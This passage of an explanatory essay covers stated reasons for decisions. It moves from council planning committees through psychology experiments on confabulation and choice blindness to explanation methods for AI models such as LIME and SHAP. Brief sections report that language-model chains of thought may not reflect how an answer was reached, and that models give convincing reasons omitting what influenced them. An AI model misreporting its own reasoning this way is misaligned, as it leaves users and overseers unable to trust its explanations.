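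In court the council relied on the minutes, which summarized the views of three councillors who supported the scheme. The three thought that fewer homes might make it unviable and that screening could limit the damage to the landscape. Carnwath replied that the council was assuming the majority agreed with those three, whereas the regulations required the reasoning of "the committee as a whole". Even if the majority did agree, nobody had explained why they preferred the developer's figures to those of their own advisers, or why they expected screening to work when their officers thought it would be "largely ineffective". In the years since, the council had not tried to write the missing reasons. The Court of Appeal had quashed the permission in 2016, and the Supreme Court upheld that order.

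English councils have no general duty to explain why they grant permission. But Carnwath held that fairness can require it, typically when councillors approve a project against their officers' advice and strong public opposition, and in a major departure from an important policy. Councillors may need to explain only where they differ from the officers, as long as they leave no genuine doubt about what they decided and why. Pinsent Masons' *Planning permission overturned for failure to give reasons* reports that the High Court later overturned a permission for six homes in Babergh because the council's reasons appeared only in the minutes and were inadequate. In another case, over a pub's skittle alley, the law firm DKLM says the council conceded that its committee had given insufficient reasons for a five-to-four vote. Any one of the five could have changed the result by voting the other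 way, so a full explanation would have to cover all of them.

Carnwath's requirement assumes that a committee has reasoning as a whole. Dover's committee may have had such reasoning without anyone recording it, but the licence panel could not meet the requirement however good its minutes were. Under a model code that Carnwath quotes, councillors who depart from their officers' advice should give their planning reasons before the vote and have them recorded. This is good advice because members then know what reason they are voting for. But on the licence panel, a motion to keep the licence because the breach was minor would get only B's vote, and one to keep it because there was no breach would get only C's. For either motion to pass, B or C would have to vote for a reason they reject. The panel's official reason would then have majority support but would have persuaded only one member.

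Some councils allow more time. Chelmsford's constitution makes the committee defer an application to a later meeting if it proposes to reject the officers' recommendation (*R(Blacker) v Chelmsford City Council*, 2023). Local Government Lawyer's *Appealing planning permission refusals* suggests adjourning so that officers can be clear about the members' reasons for a refusal. A pause also gives the officers another chance to change the members' minds. In one case, officers told a committee that was "minded to refuse" an application that planning policy gave no basis for refusing it. The High Court (2025) dismissed a claim that this advice had misled the committee.

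### Voting among chains of thought

Some AI systems also decide by vote. In the method introduced by *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), a model writes several chains of thought for one question, and the system returns the most common answer. The vote counts only the answers, so if the system displays one of the winning chains, the user sees only that chain's reasons for a decision made by vote. That chain may not even reflect how the model reached its own answer. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a case where every chain agreed on the answer, but some argued for it and others eliminated the alternatives. Its proposed method merges the chains, which can produce an argument that no single chain contains in full, much like the Brighton officers' statement. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) used 100 school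 maths problems to test whether voting makes reasoning more faithful, and counted a chain as faithful if the model gave a different answer without it. The score for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 0.27 with one chain to 0.89 with five. This is hard to believe, since drawing more chains in the same way shouldn't change the average chain. The score also doesn't test whether the displayed chain explains the vote. A more accurate display would give the vote count and one chain for each line of argument that led to the winning answer.

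## Why people explain choices they did not make

An officer who writes up a committee's vote knows that he has to find out the members' reasons. Someone who explains her own choice usually feels no need to investigate, because she made it herself. Psychologists have tested this confidence by controlling what causes people's choices, or by misleading people about what they chose, and then asking them to explain the choice.

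### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described the experiment that Bortolotti adapted for her three shoppers. Posing as consumer researchers, they showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

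Position influenced the shoppers as a group, but none of them cited it when they explained their choices moments later. We can't tell which of them chose by position without knowing it, like Roberto, and which acted on a false belief about quality, like Sylvia. Position may have worked by making the last pair look better. If so, a shopper who said "it had a finer knit" would be wrong about the stockings but right about the belief behind the choice, though the explanation would leave out what caused that belief. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

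Embarrassment is a less likely explanation in an older experiment they recount. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established was no help. All of these people said that the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not. Using one hint is no more embarrassing than using the other, but a weight on a cord looks more like the solution.

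### Explaining yourself as an onlooker would

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who are asked to explain a choice judge which factors would plausibly lead to it, rather than remembering how they made it. They base this judgement on theories of behaviour that they share with the people around them. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

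If this is right, people who never faced the choice should give much the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Other women, the observers, saw no file and said how such factors would affect their judgment.

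The table gives the correlations Nisbett and Wilson report. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Rating | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

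The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers guessed it just as well (0.98). On the other three ratings, the readers' reports had little to do with the actual effects, and the observers made nearly the same mistakes. Most people know that good credentials make a person seem intelligent, but fewer suspect that expecting to meet someone makes them rate her more kindly.

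Nisbett and Wilson found a similar match between participants' and observers' explanations in a study of word associations, though they didn't ask observers about the stockings. They had 81 male students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Observers who heard a description of the study tended to agree with the students about which word pairs had been influential, but both groups did slightly worse than chance at identifying the pairs that had affected the answers.

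Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggested a stricter test of self-knowledge. An accurate report is evidence that someone is aware of her reasons only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. The invented lender's letter program would fail this test even when the reason it gave was correct.

### Can a group result show that one person is wrong?

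In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to observe. The effect of the spilled coffee is a difference between the average ratings of people who read about it and people who didn't. Each reader saw only one file, so she couldn't compare her rating with the one she would have given otherwise.

The stocking study has the same problem. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair by chance. So position may have made no difference to some of the shoppers who picked that pair, and they would then have been right to say so. The result implies that some shoppers were wrong to deny the effect, but doesn't show which ones.

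The correlations in the table also compare averages, and each is calculated from only five factors. The readers could all have overstated the effect of good credentials, while those most influenced by the credentials still reported the most influence. The averages would hide this insight into their own judgments. Smith and Miller reanalysed the study and concluded that the readers clearly did have some access to their mental processes. They also complained that nothing could refute the original thesis, which is understandable because Nisbett and Wilson attributed even correct reports to a shared theory that happened to fit.

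*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that participants may have picked up cues about which answers the experimenters expected, and that agreement with observers is a confounded test of self-knowledge. In the intelligence ratings, for example, readers who knew exactly what had influenced them would also have agreed with observers who guessed well. Agreement is evidence against self-knowledge only when both groups are wrong, as they were about the other three ratings.

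These objections defeat the claim that people never have access to their reasons, which Nisbett and Wilson said their studies couldn't prove. Later experiments found that people often can report what influenced them. But the theory of shared explanations accounts for why readers and observers made such similar mistakes about liking, sympathy and flexibility, and the objections don't.

### The swapped photographs

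Later experimenters avoided part of Smith and Miller's objection by studying cases where they knew what each person had chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

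Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). The total rose to no more than 26% with the swaps they reported afterwards, including those they identified only after hearing about the trick. Participants with unlimited viewing time did somewhat better, but they did no better with dissimilar faces than with similar ones. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

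They then compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices. Raters who didn't know which were which scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference. The reasons were also about equally long, and participants were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say after a swap. Participants questioned their own motives more often in those cases, but in only 5% of the reports.

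Some people gave reasons that could not have applied to their original choice. A person who had picked a blonde woman, for example, might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others unwittingly described the face they had picked, as when someone looking at a solemn face said he chose the woman because she smiled.

The participant who mentions dark hair is explaining a choice he never made, so he has no true reason to report. He must be using the picture in front of him and his ideas about what makes a face attractive. This shows that an ordinary person can give a sincere, detailed reason without any access to a cause.

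It doesn't show that he also invents reasons when the photograph is the right one. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of their results, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful reports need proof. But people might remember their reasons when the photograph is right, invent them when it is wrong, and still produce similar sentences. Some participants may also have taken the question as Swati did, as a request to say what was attractive about the woman in the picture, which they could answer by looking at her.

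### Did they simply forget?

A participant who accepts the wrong photograph may have forgotten which face she chose. In the supplement to their 2005 paper, Johansson and colleagues consider this and two related explanations: people may have taken in too little about the faces, forgotten the details in the two seconds or so while the card was out of sight, or remembered both faces without comparing them. They reply that none of these fits popular theories of choice, in which an intention guides the action and people check the result against it. That may be a problem for the theories, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, and they draw no conclusion about the mechanism.

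Inattention seems unlikely to explain why people miss the switch. In an earlier version of the experiment, the same team tracked participants' eyes and confirmed that they looked at the faces both before and after choosing. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), people chose between two jams or two teas and then immediately sampled what they thought was their choice again, but the experimenters had secretly switched it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

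If forgetting explains all of these results, the experiments would show less about introspection, because a participant might have known exactly why she preferred a face when she pointed to it. But they would still show that she later explained a choice she had forgotten, without noticing that she had no basis for the explanation. A loan officer who refuses someone in March and writes up the reasons in June is in a similar position, and she may even be able to explain a refusal she never made if the file lists the wrong applicant.

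### Moral and political opinions

A preference between two strangers' faces doesn't matter much to most people. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same approach with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles and half rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a strip of paper on the questionnaire stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a version with some statements reversed. A person who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

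The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, after reversing two of them. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal. Even when people had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed the reversal 31% of the time. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

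Forgetting is a less plausible explanation here, because most people with a settled view on surveillance would not need to remember their answer. But participants could see their own marks on the form, and it is reasonable to trust a written record over memory. Those who noticed a problem generally assumed that they had misread the question. Adults can also easily argue either side of a familiar dispute. A participant's argument for surveillance may be a good justification for permitting it, but it can't explain her original answer, because she had answered the other way.

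Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) repeated the trick during Sweden's 2010 election campaign, using a survey on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). An experimenter watched each of 113 participants fill in the survey and secretly prepared a second copy with answers that favoured the other side. He changed an average of about seven answers per person and asked participants to explain about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp.

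The experimenter then asked again how they intended to vote. On a 100-point scale, they had moved an average of 16 points towards the side that the false score favoured, compared with 2 points towards their true score among 47 people whose answers he left alone. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other. The paper's headline figure of 48% open to switching includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. The experimenters told everyone about the trick straight afterwards, so they could not find out whether the changes would have lasted.

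### Does defending a false answer change the opinion?

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed the explanation for a week. They ran the experiment with 140 people and repeated it with 232 others. Participants marked their views on 12 political proposals on a tablet, then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of those four marks to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the others also had to explain it. Anyone could press a button to change an answer, and participants corrected about half of the altered ones.

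The safest comparison is between all the altered answers and all the unaltered ones, because the experimenters chose at random which to alter. When people rated the proposals again a few minutes later, their views on the altered ones had moved about 13 points further towards the false answer on a 100-point scale. A week later, the difference was about 5 points. In the second experiment, the difference was 12 points after a few minutes and 7 after a week. The effect was larger when people had accepted the false answer. A week later, they were on the opposite side from their original view in 41% of these cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered answers.

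Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that arguing for a false answer changes an opinion more than confirming it does. Among people who accepted a false answer, the opinions of those who had argued for it moved about 10 points further in both experiments. But this comparison is less secure, because people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of them, about 53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second. The false answers they still accepted may have concerned issues on which their views were already weaker. Across all the altered answers, corrected or accepted, the extra effect of arguing was only about 3 points and was not statistically significant in either experiment. In the second experiment, people who spent longer defending an accepted answer didn't change their opinions more than those who were brief.

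There is good evidence that a false record of someone's opinion can change the opinion for at least a week, and weaker evidence that defending the false record adds to the change. However, Strandberg and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with faces found a change in preferences that had disappeared a week later. Such changes make it harder to check a stated reason by asking for it again. Someone who makes up a reason for one decision may come to believe it and act on it the next time. If she then repeats the reason consistently, that shows what she thinks now, but not why she made the original decision.

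### The shovel and the snow

In all these experiments, the same person chose and explained. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a boy known as P.S., in whom these two jobs were physically separated. To treat his severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left hemisphere produces speech in most people and processes what they see to the right of where they are looking. The right hemisphere processes what they see to the left and mainly controls the left hand.

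Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the boy's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere could see that he had chosen a shovel, but it had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga later called the process that produces such explanations the *interpreter*.

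The boy's remark about the shed is the explanation here that most resembles a spokeswoman's guess, because one hemisphere had received the picture that prompted him to choose the shovel and the other controlled his speech. But he was one patient with an unusual brain, so his case can't show how often people with intact brains explain choices this way. Healthy people's hemispheres constantly exchange information, so the one controlling speech would normally have had access to the picture of the snow.

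Researchers also disagree about how divided such patients are. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say whether something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and where, and could respond correctly with either hand, but could not compare objects on the left with objects on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious minds. Others replied that the hemispheres may exchange simple information by other routes, or that one may pick up cues from the movements the other causes.

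If Pinto is right, it is misleading to describe the boy's right hemisphere as a separate person who chose the shovel. But the point about his explanation requires only that the snow influenced his choice and that this information didn't reach whatever produced his answer.

### Why a fluent, sincere answer proves so little

The experimenters give similar accounts of what people do in these situations. Nisbett and Wilson think people apply a general theory of behaviour to themselves. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study of choice blindness about politics, suggests that participants interpret their own survey answers and infer reasons for them, much as they might with someone else's. The boy likewise saw himself pointing to a shovel and found a sensible reason for it.

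Listeners can't easily catch mistakes of this kind, because they judge an explanation plausible if it fits their own ideas about why people do things, and the speaker probably used the same ideas to construct it. The observers in the Bellows study would have found the readers' reports about liking the applicant convincing, because the observers expected the same influences.

Fluency is evidence that an explanation is accurate only if people are more fluent when they know their reasons. Suppose that 90% of people who know their reasons answer fluently, and so do 90% of those who are guessing. A listener then learns nothing from a fluent answer about whether the speaker is guessing. The photograph experiment suggests that the two rates can be close, since raters found explanations of real and swapped choices equally detailed and equally certain.

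A sincere explanation is less likely to be a pretext, but it can still be a confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people feel sure of an explanation when it involves a few noticeable and plausible causes, whether or not those causes had any effect. If they are right, a person's confidence in an explanation is little evidence that it is correct. Researchers have since found that language models can also give convincing reasons that leave out what influenced their answers.

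A person's stated reason is more informative if an onlooker would not have guessed it. When a loan officer says she refused an applicant because his income was low, she may be reporting her decision or repeating what everyone knows about lending. If she says she refused him because his family once sued hers, she can't have got that from a general theory of how loan officers behave. She might still be wrong about why she refused him, but she is drawing on something her assistant could not have known from the file alone.

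## When people do know why they chose

The stocking shoppers and the people shown swapped photographs had little chance of giving the right reason. People do much better in other situations, and psychologists have some idea why.

### What people noticed and what they work out

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that whether people can report their thinking accurately depends mainly on what they were attending to. Someone doing a sum in her head attends to the intermediate results, so she can say them aloud as she goes or remember them shortly afterwards. If someone asks her about something she never attended to, she has no memory of it and has to infer an answer, which may be wrong. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the mistakes Nisbett and Wilson had collected.

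People often haven't noticed enough to answer questions about their motives and reasons. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" have the same problem, because people must summarize many occasions they only partly remember. Practice makes it even harder to answer, because the steps become automatic. A new loan officer who reads a file line by line may remember stopping at the income. After ten thousand files, she may see at a glance that she will refuse the loan, and have no steps to remember.

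Some answers are also better evidence than others. If someone who has solved a puzzle is asked whether she broke it into smaller parts, she can say yes without remembering anything. Ericsson and Simon would give more credit to someone who immediately named a particular part, if it was relevant to the puzzle and fitted the other evidence of how she solved it. In the photograph experiment, detail proved nothing because people could get it from the picture in front of them. Details of the steps a person took are more useful if someone can check them.

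Attending to something is still not the same as acting on it: the loan officer with the grudge had noticed the man's income too.

### Asking how instead of why

If people did notice something, better questions might help them recall it. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the swapped-photograph experiment with 30 students, each due to get the wrong photograph three times. Twice, the interviewer just asked the student to look at the picture and say why she had chosen it. The other time, the interviewer gave it back face down and talked to her for 17 to 45 minutes before she turned it over. The interviewer helped her recall the moment of choosing by asking what she had looked at and what happened next, but never asked "why".

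Students detected 80% of the swaps after the long interview, compared with 33% after the ordinary question. (Both figures include swaps they reported only at the end of the experiment.) So forgetting can't fully explain choice blindness. Many people who accept the wrong face could apparently have remembered the right one if something had made them try.

Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable. This is a bigger claim, because a student can remember a face perfectly and be wrong about why she preferred it. The researchers suggest checking remarks such as "I started with the hair" against recordings of eye movements, but they didn't do this. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong, and spending half an hour recalling a face helps a student notice that it has changed.

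### Memory mixed with what others say

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure how much information people had when they reported a choice. They showed 30 people a face and a spiral, superimposed, and told them to concentrate on whichever they liked. A computer used electrical signals from the scalp to work out which image each person was attending to. The screen then showed one of the images as feedback about the person's choice, but in a quarter of the trials the researchers deliberately showed the wrong one. People then reported which image they had chosen and how sure they were, but not why they had chosen it.

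Participants' reports agreed with the computer 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. With either kind of feedback, agreement was higher when the brain signal clearly favoured one image. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine some internal evidence of their choice with what they are told about it, and rely more on what they are told when the internal evidence is weak and variable.

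Other experiments fit this account. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable. But *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* found that warning people to look out for false feedback didn't fully stop them from claiming choices they hadn't made.

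After false feedback, confident reports agreed with the computer only 46% of the time and hesitant ones 66%, the reverse of the usual pattern. Rebouillat and colleagues describe this as confident confabulation, but the computer's errors could explain at least part of the reversal. In training, it identified the right image only about 78% of the time. Whenever it got someone's choice wrong, the "false" feedback showed the image she had actually chosen. She would then confidently agree with the feedback, and the researchers would count her as confabulating. These errors can't explain why false feedback lowered agreement overall, because the computer was equally likely to be wrong before either kind of feedback.

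### A hundred choices between homes

The best evidence that people can know their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The study compared how much each consideration affected people's choices with how much they said it had.

Participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results:

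value of a home = (weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen quality) + … and so on for all nine

The more valuable home isn't certain to win, but the larger the gap in value, the more likely she is to choose it.

Suppose home A scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen, home B scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen, and they are otherwise equal. If someone gives size a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.2, A is worth 0.8 to her and B 0.6, so she will probably choose A. If her weights are 0.4 and 0.6, A is worth 0.4 and B 0.8, so she will probably choose B. One choice reveals little about her weights, but a hundred different choices narrow them down. The researchers used a computer to find the weights that best accounted for each person's choices.

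People often take shortcuts when choosing between homes. Some decide on a single attribute, some treat every attribute they care about as equally important, and some note which home is better on each attribute but ignore by how much. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted six models, which covered full weighing without shortcuts and the possible combinations of shortcuts. Full weighing best described only 40% of participants. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody weighed fully, and so probably underestimated people's knowledge of how they chose. The researchers checked their method on simulated choosers whose weights they had set themselves, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

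After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones that had mattered and picked the most important. The researchers converted these answers into nine reported weights per person and correlated them with the nine weights from that person's choices. They ran the experiment twice with homes and once with real films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

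Other people then acted as observers. Each observer watched all of one participant's choices, estimated that participant's weights, and earned more money for more accurate estimates.

| Choices | Average correlation for the people who chose | Leaving out those who used one attribute | Average correlation for observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
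| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute and just had to name it, but the match is still close without them. People also did better than the observers, so they passed the stricter test of self-knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They passed a harder version of it, in fact, because these observers had seen every choice and not just a general description of the situation. (Researchers have since applied the same comparison of weights to language models.)

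These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home experiment to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80. The specialists were right to expect people to know less about their shortcuts. Depending on the study, 35% to 47% of participants correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

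### How far the result extends

Some of the participants' advantage over observers may come from general knowledge of their own tastes. A woman who knows she hates small homes can guess that size mattered to her without remembering any of her choices. Morris and colleagues doubt this is the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

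The experiment also made self-knowledge fairly easy. A table listed the nine attributes, none of which was embarrassing to admit using, and the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The questions covered only those attributes. The researchers also excluded anyone who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove people who aren't trying, but it may also remove people influenced by position, which the stocking shoppers failed to mention.

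Other comparisons have found a looser match. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, which is about how parents choose schools, puts the typical correlation in earlier work between 0.40 and 0.70. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) asked 471 people to choose between foods that differed on nine attributes. Only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that had most influenced their choices, as estimated from those choices, hardly better than the 11% expected from guessing. But Farber had only 27 choices from each person, and simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that measuring one person's weights takes many more. Some participants may therefore have been right about themselves when the estimate from their choices was wrong.

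People's accuracy also varied widely in the home and film studies, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured, including questionnaires about self-insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A listener therefore can't pick out the accurate people by asking how well they know themselves.

Even if the weights a person reported perfectly matched those estimated from a hundred of their choices, they could still be wrong about why they made any one of them. A loan officer might correctly say that income matters most to her and existing debts come next, but be wrong about why she refused one man. If she refused him because of a lawsuit, adding his case to her other decisions would hardly change the weights a researcher estimated.

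### Magistrates, judges and other people's recommendations

Professionals who decide similar cases every day have many chances to learn their own habits. But if Ericsson and Simon are right about practice, these professionals may also have stopped noticing those habits.

English magistrates decide whether to release defendants on bail before trial. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Tom Franklin of the Magistrates' Association told MPs that magistrates do this in a series of logical steps. For example, they ask whether the defendant has any real prospect of a prison sentence, and whether bail conditions would deal with the worries about releasing him. Franklin thought many magistrates would call these decisions some of the most difficult and complex they face.

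*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models for predicting bail decisions in two courts. One weighed and combined the relevant information, as due process requires. The other checked a few factors in order and predicted a punitive decision as soon as one of them favored it. The simpler model predicted better in both courts. The factors that mattered were what the police, the prosecution and a previous bench had already decided, and Dhami called relying on these earlier decisions "passing the buck".

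In 1982, the psychologists Vladimir Konečni and Ebbe Ebbesen reported something similar about criminal sentencing in San Diego. Judges there said they considered many factors, but their sentences closely followed probation officers' recommendations.

The judges' and magistrates' own accounts could still be true, because a good prediction doesn't show how someone decided. A judge and a probation officer who read the same file and care about the same things will usually agree, even if the judge never looks at the recommendation. Dhami has a partial answer. The earlier decisions by police, prosecutors and previous benches were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, so a shared response to those characteristics probably doesn't explain why the magistrates agreed with the earlier decisions. The magistrates and the earlier decision-makers may still have all responded to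 something Dhami didn't record.

Models of very different processes can also predict the same decisions about equally well. The psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that Dhami's method let the simple rule use whatever number of factors worked best, while the weighing model had to use all of them. When both kinds of model could use the number that worked best, and each had its best settings, they did about equally well on 639 cases decided by two Israeli traffic judges. Yet the simple rule used fewer than two factors on average, and the weighing model used at least six. Nobody could tell from the fit which model was closer to how the judges reasoned, and both judges declined to discuss it.

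A counterfactual test would be more informative. Researchers could give comparable judges the same file with different recommendations and see whether their sentences differed. Comparing many stated reasons with the decisions they accompany would also help, but JUSTICE's *Remand decision-making in the Magistrates’ Court* notes that magistrates must give reasons for bail decisions but that these reasons are not publicly available.

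If Dhami is right, a magistrate who refuses bail because "the defendant may not return to court" may be repeating the prosecutor's reason without weighing it. He could be sincere, but he might have refused bail whatever the prosecutor had argued.

### Criteria that follow the candidate

People can also describe their criteria accurately without knowing why they hold them. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to evaluate applicants for police chief, some of whom were streetwise while others had more formal education. Participants rated education as more important when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it. They did not adjust their criteria this way for female applicants.

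A participant who said "I favoured him because he was educated" might well pass a test like the one in the home study, because education did count in her judgment. But her answer would leave out that education counted so much because he had it. It would also be bad advice for a rejected woman, who might get a degree and then find that the next panel wanted street experience.

The bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, because they couldn't tailor the criteria to a candidate they hadn't seen. Asking them afterwards to be more honest about their criteria would probably have achieved much less, since they may have believed what they said.

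### Asking before or after the decision

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) covers many experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to someone. This expectation is most likely to make people think carefully and question their own views if it comes before they form an opinion and they don't know what their audience thinks. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it, while those who have already committed themselves to a view tend to look for arguments to defend it.

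In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read the evidence in a murder case. The evidence they read first normally had too much influence on their verdicts, but not when they knew before reading that they would have to justify their conclusions. Telling them only after they had read the evidence made no difference, because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier, and thinking harder about their answer didn't undo that.

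Early accountability has drawbacks too. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which it made people give more weight to irrelevant information, or prefer whichever option was easiest to defend. Better thinking also doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the real one. Suppose the loan officer knows from the start that a reviewer will read her reasons. This can improve her decision, since she may realize that she has nothing against the man except the lawsuit, and approve him. But it also gives her time to search his file for a pretext, such as a low income.

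A lender can make a pretext harder to prepare by having the loan officer write down what would justify a refusal before she sees any names. She can then note what she relied on as she reads each file, before she sees anyone else's recommendation. Someone who later questions a decision would do better to ask her "What did you look at, and what did you do next?" than "Why did you refuse him?", and can check her answer against her notes.

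The *Chenery* rule against late reasons only partly fits this research. Courts set the deadline for reasons at the time an agency issues its decision, but an official may start defending her choice as soon as she has made up her mind. If an agency wants the duty to give reasons to influence the decision, its officials have to start writing their reasons while they could still be persuaded to decide differently.

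## Explanations of a model written by a second model

A loan officer can note what she relies on while she reads a file, but many AI models produce only an output, such as a score or "refuse". Developers therefore build a second program to explain that output. Like the assistant who wrote up the officer's refusal, the second program can accurately report only the information it can get about the decision.

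Some programs that explain a model run it on many similar cases and study the results. Others learn from people's explanations of their own decisions. The newest programs base their explanations on the numbers inside the model.

### Running the model on similar cases

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that developers fit to imitate another model's outputs and then use to explain them. The best-known method for building one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It explains one decision at a time and needs no access to the model's inner workings:

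1. Take the case that needs explaining, such as one refused application.
2. Make many variants of it by changing its inputs at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Weight each variant by how closely it resembles the original case.
5. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that predicts the recorded outputs as well as possible. Errors on the closest variants count most.
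6. Present the inputs with the largest weights as the reasons for the decision.

In step 5, the computer looks for the simple model *g* that makes the following total as small as possible. Here *f* is the original model, and the sum runs over all the variants *z*:

sum of [closeness of *z* × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²] + a penalty for making *g* complicated

The invented lender refused an applicant in income band 3 who had spent four years at her address, in a flagged district. She scored 6 and needed 8. LIME might change one input at a time, to income band 4, six years at the address, or no flag, and the lender would approve each variant. The surrogate would therefore give some weight to all three inputs, including the flag that letter A left out, even though LIME has no access to the formula.

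But developers have to include the flag among the inputs that LIME varies. They also decide how long the explanation is, and if they limit it to one reason, the surrogate may include her income and leave out the flag again.

### Dividing responsibility between factors

Changing one input at a time can miss factors that matter only in combination. *Shapley values* give each factor a share of the result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. Members are added one at a time, and each member's share is the average change in the winnings when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to AI models in a method called SHAP, which treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

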